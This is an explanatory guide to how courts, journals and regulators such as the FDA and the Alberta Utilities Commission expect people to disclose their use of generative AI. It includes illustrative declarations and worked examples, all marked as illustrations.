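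New South Wales is more cautious and doesn't let experts use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The application must identify the program, its proposed use and benefit, and any documents the expert proposes to enter into it. Some injury and negligence claims need a report at the outset, before there is a judge to ask, so the parties seek permission afterwards to rely on the report. Lawyers must tell their experts about these rules when instructing them.

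In the Bond Solon survey, published in November 2025, 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. Experts who answer surveys may not be typical, and the share has probably grown since. The figure also doesn't show how many of them had told the court.

The best-known failure is *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided by a federal court in Minnesota in January 2025. The witness was an expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation. According to Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, his declaration included AI-generated citations to two academic articles that did not exist, and the court refused to consider his testimony. The Civil Justice Council cited the case as one where failing to disclose AI use could put erroneous evidence before a court. Disclosure alone would not have corrected the citations, but it would have given his own side's lawyers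 a reason to check them before filing.

In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case, an independent social worker instructed as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to generate a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give it considerable weight. Describing the software more fully would not have solved this problem, because a court that asks for a parenting assessment mainly wants the professional's own judgement.

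### What an opponent needs

An expert's AI declaration is useful if the opposing party can use it to check the work. In New South Wales, an expert who has permission to use AI must state which parts of the report they used it for and name the program and version. An annex must record how the expert used AI, including prompts, default values and any variables the expert set. The court can waive the annex if it would be too long or unnecessary. If a professional code governs the expert's use of AI, the expert attaches the code too.

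In England, the council first proposed that experts explain every non-administrative use of AI and always identify the tool. In October it recommended a declaration only where AI has generated or influenced the substantive content, with enough information for the court and the other side to test the evidence. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, expects that information to include the method and confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose. She thinks experts will need to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

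That is sensible for drafting, where the expert adopts every sentence and the brand of chatbot matters little. For analysis it asks for too little. An opponent who wants to rerun a classification or a statistical test needs the tool and its version, as well as the input, the instructions and the settings. The output should be there too, because a language model may give a different answer the second time. A declaration that meets this standard might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

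> I used ChatGPT to sort 4,000 inspection records by type of fault. Appendix B contains the ChatGPT version, my instructions, the records and the full output. I chose 200 records at random and sorted them myself, and my results differed from ChatGPT's on six. I formed the opinions in section 5 myself and wrote them without AI.

If the expert's own sorting is right, the software made mistakes in 3% of the sample. At that rate the full set would contain about 120 errors, though allowing for chance in the sample, the number could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 250. The errors hardly matter if the expert's conclusion rests on a difference of 1,000 records between two types of fault, but if the difference is only 40, the opponent has good reason to ask about them in cross-examination.

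Not every use needs this much detail. The council found it hard to see why an expert should necessarily disclose using AI for research or to extract material from a large set of documents, but it also thought undisclosed use could undermine the level playing field between experts. Extraction is the harder case, because a tool that misses one awkward document can change the expert's opinion. An expert who relied on the tool to find everything relevant should probably say so, but one who used it to find a page they then read should not have to.

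### Disclosing before a rule requires it

At the Bond Solon Expert Witness Conference in November 2026, Smith encouraged experts to begin disclosing AI use immediately rather than wait for the rule committee (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Experts who do not properly indicate AI use that may "directly or even indirectly" influence their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination. Smith's deeper concern was "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

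She advises experts to confirm, when they receive instructions, whether they may use AI at all, since intellectual property, data protection or regulatory rules may prevent it. Even if the instructions don't mention AI, she says, experts should tell the solicitor what they intend to use and discuss it.

An expert may fear, with some reason, that declaring AI use will give the other side grounds for attack. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September 2026 on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report. But disclosure lets an expert prepare an explanation and show how the work was checked, while an expert whose AI use comes out under questioning has to defend both the work and not disclosing it.

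### Machine output with no expert

All these duties depend on a person answering for the evidence. US rule-makers have considered what should happen when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. The law firm Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the prosecution's theory. Law360 mentions software that analyses whether two works are similar enough to support a copyright claim.

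Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered that evidence coming from a witness. It exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments". The proposal set conditions for admitting evidence and did not require parties to declare AI use, but a party could hardly have met those conditions without explaining how the system worked.

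The proposal, published for comment in August 2025, has stalled. By May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In June its parent committee sent the rule back for further study instead of advancing it, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference in the fall. By November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario's rules on AI evidence are also still in draft.

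The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant. The Justice Department took a similar view, arguing that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs (Williams, 2026, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) criticized the definition because a computer printout is literally "machine-generated evidence". One witness at the January hearing objected to judging algorithms in language written for human experts and wanted the committee to take the time to write standards for machines.

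The objection about vocabulary is the strongest. The same four requirements may be harder to apply to a model's report, which can't explain an assumption or concede a mistake under questioning as an expert can. The claim of redundancy is weaker, because Rule 702 is written for a witness who qualifies as an expert, and the proposal dealt with cases that have no such witness. Many judges would probably apply the same standard by analogy, but a party opposing the evidence could not count on it.

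For now, Williams advises American litigators to prepare material that validates and explains any AI-based evidence, since the principles behind Rule 702 are likely to shape whatever rule emerges. A party who can call an expert to present that material should do so, because Rule 702 then plainly applies and the other side can question the expert.

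## What to tell a journal about AI in a paper

An expert witness who uses AI in an analysis has to describe it well enough for the other side to test the result. A researcher should give a journal's readers much the same description. Because authors get credit for a paper as well as responsibility for it, journals also ask whose work it is, which courts mostly don't.

The best starting point is the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many medical journals follow. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a Section V on AI. These are only recommendations, and a journal's own instructions may be stricter, so an author still has to read those too.

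### What the medical editors changed

Authors' duties changed less than one might expect from a whole new section. An earlier version of ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* already told journals to ask about AI use at submission, told authors to describe that use in both the cover letter and the paper, and barred listing chatbots as authors. The current text repeats these rules almost word for word.

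In Section V, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may require corrective action and may count as misconduct in some circumstances. *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says editors should ask authors about AI and bear in mind that some will not admit to using it. The section's opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, extends the duty to disclose to reviewers, editors and publishers, so anyone who uses AI should say which tool they used and why.

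The advice on confidentiality has also become firmer. According to Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI*, the ICMJE told editors in its January 2024 update to be aware that processing manuscripts with AI might breach confidentiality. The ICMJE now tells editors not to upload a manuscript to a system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

### Who may be an author

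ICMJE sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work's design or data, and must have drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content. The author must also have approved the final version and agreed to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the whole work. Anyone who meets only some of these conditions belongs in the acknowledgements.

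A language model can plausibly meet the first two conditions, but ICMJE excludes it from authorship because it cannot be responsible for the work. If someone questions a figure three years after publication, the journal needs a person who can find the data and explain it. Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest scientific publishers, exclude AI tools for the same reason, and so does Cambridge University Press in *Preparing your materials*.

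ICMJE's authorship conditions exclude a colleague who only edited the language, just as they exclude AI, so in this respect ICMJE treats AI like a human helper. But ICMJE also advises editors to make the corresponding author get written permission from everyone the paper thanks, because readers may take a name in the acknowledgements as an endorsement. No one will read a chatbot's name that way, so mentioning it there only tells readers how the authors wrote the paper.

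A paper's AI disclosure covers every author, so it can be false if one of them used a chatbot and didn't mention it. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, should ask each co-author about AI use before submitting. ICMJE already expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts.

### Where to report each use

ICMJE asks authors to describe their AI use in the cover letter and again in the paper. The editor needs the description in the letter to decide whether the use was acceptable, and the statement in the paper informs readers who will rely on the results. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) suggests that publishers consider separately whether to require declarations at submission and in the published article.

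Within the paper, the place depends on what the AI did:

| What the AI did | ICMJE | Elsevier |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with the writing | Acknowledgements | Separate declaration just before the references |
| Collected or analysed data | Methods | Methods |
| Drew an explanatory diagram | Methods | Caption and declaration |

The methods section needs the most detail. ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* asks for enough information for someone else to replicate the approach, including the tool, its version and, where applicable, the prompts. "We used ChatGPT to analyse the interviews" would not be enough, because a reader could not repeat the analysis.

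Authors may not cite AI output as a primary source. If a chatbot supplies a fact, the author has to find and cite the original research. ICMJE also expects authors to check each reference against the original or in PubMed, a public database of medical papers. They should be able to attest that each reference supports the statement it follows. Lawyers who use AI in New South Wales have a similar duty.

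Few uses of AI clearly need no disclosure. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* (2026) exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation, reference managers used without their generative features, and assistive technology that a disabled author uses solely for accessibility. ICMJE calls AI spell-checking generally acceptable but does not say that authors may leave it undisclosed.

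### Where the policies conflict

Researchers often submit a rejected paper to another journal, which may require a different account of the same work. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI use by risk: green for uses that only assist, amber for those that may influence interpretation, and red for those the publisher forbids, such as presenting an AI system's conclusions as a person's. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, instead lists research tasks in its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, with disclosure required for some and recommended for others. The policies differ most on copy-editing, prompts and images.

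| | ICMJE | Elsevier | Springer Nature | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI edits the language | Acknowledge it | Declare it if sentences or structure change substantively | Declare it | Disclosure recommended |
| Prompts | In the methods, for AI used in the study | Keep them in case an editor asks | In the manuscript | Not specified |
| AI draws a scientific diagram | Allowed, with a description | Allowed, with a caption and a declaration | Generally not allowed | Disclosure recommended |

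Springer Nature changed its position on AI-assisted copy-editing during 2026. In March, its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempted such editing from declaration, but the current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that authors should declare it. The August policy is less clear. It classes polishing the language as green and says only that disclosing this use "enhances trust and transparency", so an author who relies on the policy alone could reasonably think disclosure was optional.

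ICLR requires the least disclosure about prose and the most about research. Authors must disclose AI help with hypotheses, experiments, proofs, data cleaning and interpreting results, but the conference only recommends disclosing AI drafting of parts of the paper. They must also disclose AI translation, which is odd because drafting a passage gives the AI far more freedom than translating one. Elsevier also wants authors to declare translation and have it checked by someone who knows both languages and the science.

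The rules on prompts vary for a better reason. A prompt used to sort the data is part of the method, and a reader may want to reuse it, but hardly anyone will want the prompts used to shorten the introduction. ICMJE draws this distinction, but Springer Nature's guidance asks for tool versions, dates of use and prompts without limiting them to research use. Some journals require more. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat medicine, requires the full prompt and the date and time of the query when AI has generated research results, and a description in the abstract as well as the methods.

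An author who breaks a journal's rules on AI images may lose the figure. Springer Nature generally bars generative AI images, including scientific diagrams, citing copyright law and publication ethics, but the ban doesn't cover flow charts and simple graphs. Elsevier's rules depend more on whether the image serves as evidence. Authors may use AI to draw schematics, or to plot data if the plot follows from the data by a reproducible method, but not to create or alter a microscope image or an X-ray. Elsevier doesn't even allow AI to adjust the brightness of such an image, which Springer Nature's guidance accepts if the change hides nothing. The safest course is not to use generative AI to create or alter any image that serves as evidence.

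arXiv, the server where many researchers post papers before peer review, takes a simpler approach. It expects authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in whatever way their field reports its methods, and it punishes carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that after finding such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to The Next Web. Declaring the AI use would not excuse the author, since the offence is failing to check.

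### One statement for all of them

Suppose a team studies 3,000 written comments from hospital patients. The researchers use ChatGPT to sort the comments by theme, to edit the language of the paper and to draft a flow chart of the study. The following declaration, placed just before the references, is written to meet the strictest demand of each policy (the wording and details are an illustration):

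> **Declaration of generative AI use.** We used ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) between 2 and 20 February 2026 to sort patient comments by theme, edit the language of the manuscript and draft the flow chart in Figure 1. The Methods section describes the sorting, and Appendix A contains all our prompts. Two of us sorted 300 comments by hand to check the results. We did not use generative AI to create synthetic data, develop concepts or hypotheses, design the study, implement its methods, translate text, clean data or interpret results. The study contains no mathematical claims or proofs. We have checked and edited everything the tool produced, and we take full responsibility for the article.

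The dates and prompts are there for Springer Nature, and the list of tasks for which the team did not use AI is there for ICLR, whose sample statement includes a similar list. The text therefore declares both use and non-use. The list also shows readers that the team considered each task instead of stopping at the first one they remembered.

The team should also disclose its AI use in four other places. The methods section should repeat the tool and version and explain the sorting. The flow chart's caption should give the tool and version and state that the authors edited the result. The acknowledgements should mention the language editing, as ICMJE asks, and the cover letter should summarise all three uses. ICLR has a submission form instead of a letter, and its reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, so a statement there must not identify the two people who checked the comments.

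Many journal editors will want less detail than this. An Elsevier author could describe the editing in two sentences and put the sorting in the methods. The long version is useful as a master copy that the authors can cut to fit what each journal asks for.

### Reviewers and editors

Before a journal accepts a paper, it sends the manuscript to other researchers for review. These reviewers also use AI, but their duties differ from an author's because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot risks exposing someone else's unpublished work. An author who does this risks only their own, at least if the co-authors agree and no patient data is involved.

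ICMJE treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' privileged communication. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, keep the manuscript confidential, and tell the journal what they used. Elsevier adds that uploading a paper may violate the authors' proprietary rights and, if the paper contains personal data, privacy law. Confidentiality is a natural first concern because an editor can discard a bad review but can't recall a manuscript from a company that has kept it. In a study of 100 leading medical journals reported by AJMC, a health-care journal, 46 prohibited AI in peer review and 32 allowed limited use. Of those with guidance on AI, 91% barred reviewers from uploading manuscript content.

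Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI on a manuscript if the tool is secure. Springer Nature says that limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable in a secure or institutionally approved system, if the reviewer has checked its data policy. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to polish a report they wrote themselves or to search for background literature, but only with private tools, which it defines as tools that do not retain, share or learn from what people type. It forbids them to upload any part of the manuscript, even to these tools. The International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) bans AI from reviewing altogether. Its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* points out that even a draft review can reveal what a paper contains. ISCA reviewers must also destroy their copies of submissions, which is hard to guarantee once an AI company has one.

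Confidentiality cannot justify every restriction, though. A model running on the reviewer's own computer need not send the manuscript to anyone. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave reviewers two sets of rules for 2026, one prohibiting AI and one allowing them to put submissions into privacy-compliant tools. Even under the permissive rules, ICML's *LLM Policy* prohibits reviewers from asking the AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for an outline of the review. That restriction protects the reviewer's judgement. Authors could ask a chatbot themselves, but they submitted their work to be assessed by a colleague.

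The two sets of rules reflect a division among reviewers. ICML asked 500 past reviewers which they preferred, and the 74 who replied, a small and self-selected group, were about evenly divided. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that in March 2026 the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author had broken the AI rules when reviewing someone else's paper.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use AI, but anyone who generates or edits part of a review with it must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can compare the versions, but the paper's authors never see the first version. The conference asks nothing this demanding of authors. The requirement also gives reviewers a good reason not to use AI, which is what the organisers recommend.

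Editors have the same duty of confidentiality, and ICMJE asks journals that use AI for copy-editing to say so in their information for authors. Elsevier forbids its academic editors to upload manuscripts to AI tools, but uses its own AI to find reviewers, detect duplicate submissions and check papers for breaches of its policies. This difference is defensible because the publisher controls how its own systems store data, but authors can reasonably expect to be told about both the ban and the company's own use of AI. Editors who screen manuscripts for AI-written text also have to be careful, because some detectors keep uploads and train on them.

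### Credit in mathematics

Mathematicians have been arguing about what to do when the AI did the important part of the work, a problem that most journal policies have avoided. In June 2026, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses. It had more than 130 signatories at launch, according to Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics*, and 4,443 by July, according to its *Signatories* page. Leiden University (2026) described the questions behind it as who is responsible for errors in a proof that no one fully understands, who gets credit if the proof is right, and how anyone can tell a new idea from an old one that the AI has reworked without attribution.

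The declaration reserves credit for humans. A company whose model finds a proof might prefer to list itself or the model as the author.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) would accept neither a company's name alone nor a model as the author. It allows a group to sign under its collective name only if the paper also identifies the members who take credit and responsibility. A company's name alone gives readers no person to ask, and a model cannot agree to be accountable. Mathematics journals don't have to follow ICMJE, but the reason for its rule applies to them too, because someone has to reply when a reader finds a gap in the argument.

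Listing the model as an author would still help readers see where the work came from. If a model found the decisive step and only people sign the paper, readers will credit the people with the idea. Springer Nature forbids authors from presenting AI conclusions as human for this reason. But a byline also shows who answers for the work, and a model can't do that.

In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, a mathematician writing as profbachman doubts that the declaration can protect human credit. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the earlier results those depend on. The blogger argues that as AI proofs multiply, human work will move further back in this chain and go uncited. The declaration acknowledges that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result, but the blogger sees nothing in its recommendations that would prevent this. The objection is strong,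 although mathematicians' older work already disappears from citations in the same way.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Proof-checking software can confirm that a formal proof is correct whether a person or an AI wrote it. If journals cared only about accuracy, the dispute in mathematics would not matter, and an author could submit a checked proof without mentioning AI.

Credit matters because universities and funders judge researchers partly by their papers, and ICMJE notes that authorship has academic, social and financial implications. AI tools may reproduce an idea or a passage without attribution, which can take credit from the person who came up with it even if the paper is correct. ICMJE therefore makes the human authors responsible for finding and citing the source.

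Accountability matters because most research, unlike a formal proof, cannot be checked from the text alone. Reviewers rarely see the laboratory or rerun the experiment, so readers have to trust that the authors did what they describe. ICMJE expects the corresponding author to remain available after publication to answer criticism and supply data. Disclosing AI use lets readers know which parts of the work the authors must vouch for but did not do themselves.

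One of the four conditions of authorship is a substantial contribution to the design, the data or the interpretation. If an agent does all of that and a researcher only checks the result, the agent can't be an author, and it isn't clear that the researcher qualifies. Strictly applied, the conditions would leave a correct and useful paper with no author. Many journals already publish a statement of who contributed what, which ICMJE strongly encourages. That statement could record that a model found the result and that a named person checked it and will answer for it, without calling the model an author or crediting the person with the discovery.

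## What to tell a regulator about AI in a filing

Journals ask authors about AI use in both writing and research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, asks almost only about research. A company can have a chatbot draft a whole application without disclosing it, but if the company used a model to help show that the drug is safe, effective or well made, the FDA may want to know how the company built and tested that model.

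The main text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), addressed to sponsors, the companies that take responsibility for a clinical trial or an application to market a drug. FDA guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach that meets the law.

### Still a draft

The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and took comments until April of that year. It was still a draft in July 2026 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). The agency's drug centre lists its current documents on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which a sponsor should check before relying on the draft. Newer FDA pages may call AI "super intelligence" or SI, the name federal agencies now use under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

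Staff changes may prolong the wait. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. The drug centre is still planning other guidance. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the centre's July agenda added a document on checking the software of AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre does not have to follow this agenda.

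Sponsors have good reason to use the draft guidance anyway. The FDA handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so its reviewers were asking about models before the guidance existed. Henderson advises companies to start describing any model whose output might end up in a submission well before they write the submission.

### The seven steps

The method defines three terms. The question of interest is the specific question or decision the model helps with. The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering that question, including whether other evidence also informs the answer. Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.

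Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the answer were wrong. Neither rating measures the model's accuracy, so even a very accurate model can carry high risk. The sponsor has to rate the risk before deciding how much proof of accuracy to collect.

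| Step | What the sponsor does | What the FDA receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the question of interest | The question |
| 2 | Defines the context of use | A description of what the model does and what other evidence counts |
| 3 | Assesses model risk | The assessment, which the FDA may discuss with the sponsor |
| 4 | Plans how to show that the model can be trusted in that context | A credibility assessment plan, if the sponsor consults the agency |
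| 5 | Carries out the plan | Nothing new |
| 6 | Records the results and any departures from the plan | A credibility assessment report, submitted or kept for inspection |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is good enough | The FDA may reach its own view |

The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the first four steps with it before they start the fifth. Sponsors should bring at least the question, the context of use, the risk assessment and an outline of the proposed checks to that meeting. They can then describe their use of AI while there is still time to change the plan, whereas courts and journals usually hear about it after the work is finished.

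### A model that sends trial participants home

The draft's worked example stops at the third step. A company is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants so they can go home.

The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and do not need to stay. The context of use might read as follows (the wording is an illustration based on the FDA's description):

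> The model predicts each participant's risk of the reaction from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants it places in the low-risk group go home after dosing and are monitored there. All others stay in hospital for 24 hours. No other information affects this decision.

Model influence is high because the model alone determines the decision. Decision consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home because of the model's output could have the reaction far from treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

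At the fourth step, the sponsor of a high-risk model should expect to describe nearly everything about it:

- **The model:** its inputs, outputs and architecture, and the reasons for choosing that approach.
- **The development data:** where the records came from, how people labelled them, and why they represent the participants in the new trial.
- **The training:** the learning method, the settings and the steps taken to stop the model from fitting quirks of the old data.
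- **The test:** how the model performed on data it had not seen, with its limitations and possible biases.

If the company started from a model that someone else had trained, the FDA also wants to know what data that model was trained on. That is reasonable to ask about a small medical model, but a company that builds on a commercial language model may be unable to answer, since developers rarely publish their full training data.

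Some invented figures show why the test needs so much detail. Suppose the company tries the model on 400 participants from an earlier trial, none of whose records it used in development. Forty of them had the reaction. The model rates 200 people as low risk, including two who had the reaction. The company could truthfully report that 99% of the people the model would have sent home did not have the reaction. But in a new trial of 1,000 similar participants, about 500 would go home, and about five of them would have a life-threatening reaction at home.

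The model also caught 38 of the 40 reactions, or 95%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 83% to 99%. The FDA asks for a range like this, called a confidence interval, with every performance estimate. Here, a reviewer would probably be more concerned about the 83% than the 95%.

If the results are not good enough, the sponsor can, at the seventh step, add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. It can also revise or abandon the proposed use. For Drug A, a control might be a nurse visiting each participant at home that evening.

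### When less detail is enough

Either rating can change without the other. The table shows variations of the example. The FDA rated the first version itself, and a factory example in the draft supports the rating of the second. The last two ratings extend the same pattern, in which risk rises with either factor.

| Version | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone decides, and the reaction is life-threatening | High | High | High |
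| Doctors decide from an examination and a blood test, with the model's rating as a minor extra, and the reaction is life-threatening | Low | High | Medium |
| The model alone decides, and the reaction is a mild rash | High | Low | Probably medium |
| Doctors decide as above, and the reaction is a mild rash | Low | Low | Low |

In the factory example, an AI camera system checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch without the system, so the system's influence is low and the risk is medium.

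Adding a doctor in the second version lowers the model's influence but not the consequence rating, because the FDA wants sponsors to judge the harm from a wrong answer regardless of how they use the model. In the third version, the five people who react at home would itch for an evening, so the same test results that looked alarming for Drug A might be acceptable.

The agency may request every category of information on its list, and more, for a high-risk model, but very little for some low-risk models. It sets no fixed list for medium-risk models, so their sponsors have to agree on the amount of detail with reviewers. The second version would probably need much the same description of the test as the first, with looser targets, plus an explanation of how the doctors reach their decision.

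This arrangement gives a sponsor a reason to rely less on the model, because more independent evidence means less to document. It may also tempt a company to add a doctor who approves whatever the model recommends, then claim that the model's influence is low. The FDA partly anticipates this by asking that, where a person works with the model, the evaluation cover the two together. A sponsor could make the claim more convincing by reporting how often the doctors disagreed with the model and who turned out to be right.

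### Records that stay with the company

Much of this material may never reach the agency in a filing. A company can include the credibility assessment report in a submission or a meeting package, or keep it and produce it when the FDA asks, for example during an inspection. Sponsors should agree with the agency on which of these to do. Companies that use AI to monitor a drug's safety after approval generally keep their procedures on file in the same way. They disclose on request, but from a written record, which Irish lawyers have to organise for themselves.

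A report can also go out of date. A model's performance may fall when its input data differs from its training data, which is called data drift. Changing a supplier or a camera at a factory could cause this even if the software stays the same. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep detailed plans for monitoring such models at the site and to put a summary in the marketing application. If a change affects the model's performance, manufacturers should report it under the existing rules on changes to approved drugs.

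Makers of medical devices can get the FDA to agree in advance to a set of planned updates to an AI model. Henderson warns that drugs have no equivalent scheme by that name. The draft does point drug sponsors to an older tool. It lets them propose in the application how they will manage changes to particular elements of a model, and learn which changes they can make without submitting them first.

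### The joint principles and Europe

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten "Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development". They apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing, and monitoring after approval. The law firm McGuireWoods describes the principles as high-level and notes that they are not formal guidance, though the agencies present them as a foundation for future guidance and standards.

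The principles are useful mainly as a sign of where both agencies are heading. One covers managing a model over its life, including periodic re-evaluation and monitoring for data drift, and Henderson reads it as a hint that something like the device scheme may eventually apply to drugs. The principles do not replace the seven steps, and a sponsor can't use them to fill in a form.

The two agencies still differ on where the duty begins. The EMA's framework covers drug discovery, the stage at which researchers look for promising molecules, while the FDA's draft leaves it out. The FDA's position is easier on companies and makes sense, because a molecule proposed by an AI system must still pass the same trials as any other. But a discovery model would fall within the FDA's draft if it were put to a second use, such as predicting toxicity in place of an animal study. Henderson thinks the agencies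 are converging and advises companies not to assume that discovery tools will stay exempt. A company that plans to file with both agencies would be wise to keep the records from the start.

### Why the FDA leaves drafting out

The draft also excludes AI that a sponsor uses for "operational efficiencies", provided the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The FDA's examples include internal workflows, resource allocation and writing a regulatory submission, so the exclusion covers substantive writing as well as administrative work. A company could have AI draft the account of a trial's results without having to declare it to the FDA under this guidance, although a medical journal would expect the company to acknowledge the same use.

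The best argument for the exclusion is that the agency approves a drug based on its data. A reviewer who doubts a sentence about side effects can compare it with the trial results. No one needs to know who deserves credit for the prose, as a journal's readers might. The company is responsible for the application regardless of who drafted it.

Asking about AI use in drafting would also produce a lot of paperwork that told reviewers little. Applications are long and many people work on them, so a rule like that of Canada's Federal Court could produce lists of paragraphs that nobody had reason to read. It would also be awkward for the agency to ask, since its own staff use AI for similar work. Bilodeau says Elsa, the FDA's language model, can speed up reviews by handling support tasks such as writing and summarising reports.

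But Elsa is also a reason to disclose AI use. If a company's model drafts a summary of the safety findings and the agency's model condenses it, a misleading emphasis could pass through both without anyone checking the data. A reviewer who knew that AI had drafted the summary might choose to read the original tables.

The line between writing and evidence is also less clear than the exclusion implies. Suppose a patient's notes record that a seizure was "possibly related" to the drug, and a model drafting a short narrative for the application leaves those two words out. The company has used AI only for drafting, but a reader of the narrative would not learn that the drug may have caused the seizure. Since the exclusion does not cover drafting that affects the reliability of results, this use should arguably fall within the guidance. The FDA also lists identifying, evaluating and processing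 reports of side effects after approval among the uses the guidance covers, and summarising such a report is very close to drafting.

In practice the sponsor decides whether its use of AI is exempt, and if it decides that it is, the FDA may never learn that there was a question. The agency encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early. It has been clearer about uses that are far from exempt. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's contact for the draft, gave the example of endpoints based on AI-derived biomarkers, where a model measures the sign of disease that the trial uses to judge the drug. "The FDA will want to know about that," she said, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

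The exclusion seems right for text that a reviewer can trace to a table, but less so for narratives that condense individual patients' records, because few reviewers will have time to compare each one with its source. Declaring that AI drafted the narratives would not help much. It would be more useful for the company to certify that a person had compared each one with the patient's record, a check that would also catch careless human summaries.

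### Utility regulators, which do ask about drafting

Other regulators take the opposite approach. The Alberta Utilities Commission decides, among other things, what electricity and gas companies may charge. As of 1 April 2025 its rules of practice include a definition of generative AI and a disclosure duty, announced in the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Amendments to Rule 001 and rescinded Rule 018 and Rule 014* (2025). A party that used generative AI to prepare documentary evidence has to disclose it, and Macintosh Zheng reports that the declaration must identify the paragraphs and explain how the party used AI. A declaration for a rate application might read as follows (the details are invented):

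> We used ChatGPT to draft paragraphs 40 to 52 of the maintenance report from our engineers' inspection notes. An engineer compared each paragraph with the notes before filing.

The duty is in the evidence section of the rules. Written argument has a separate section, so a lawyer who drafts closing submissions with AI appears to have no duty under this clause. The Civil Justice Council's recommendations for England separate evidence from argument in much the same way.

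Declaring AI use by paragraph works for a written report, but not for everything a utility files. The Alberta Utilities Commission's *Rule 001* (2021), an earlier text of the same rules, counts spreadsheets, maps and video recordings as documents. Since these have no paragraphs, a party could sensibly identify the sheet, the map layer or the time range in the recording instead. Under that text, the commission can respond to a breach of its rules by making any order it needs to decide the matter fairly, adjourning until the party complies, or taking the breach into account when the party claims its costs. The 2025 amendments did not change that section.

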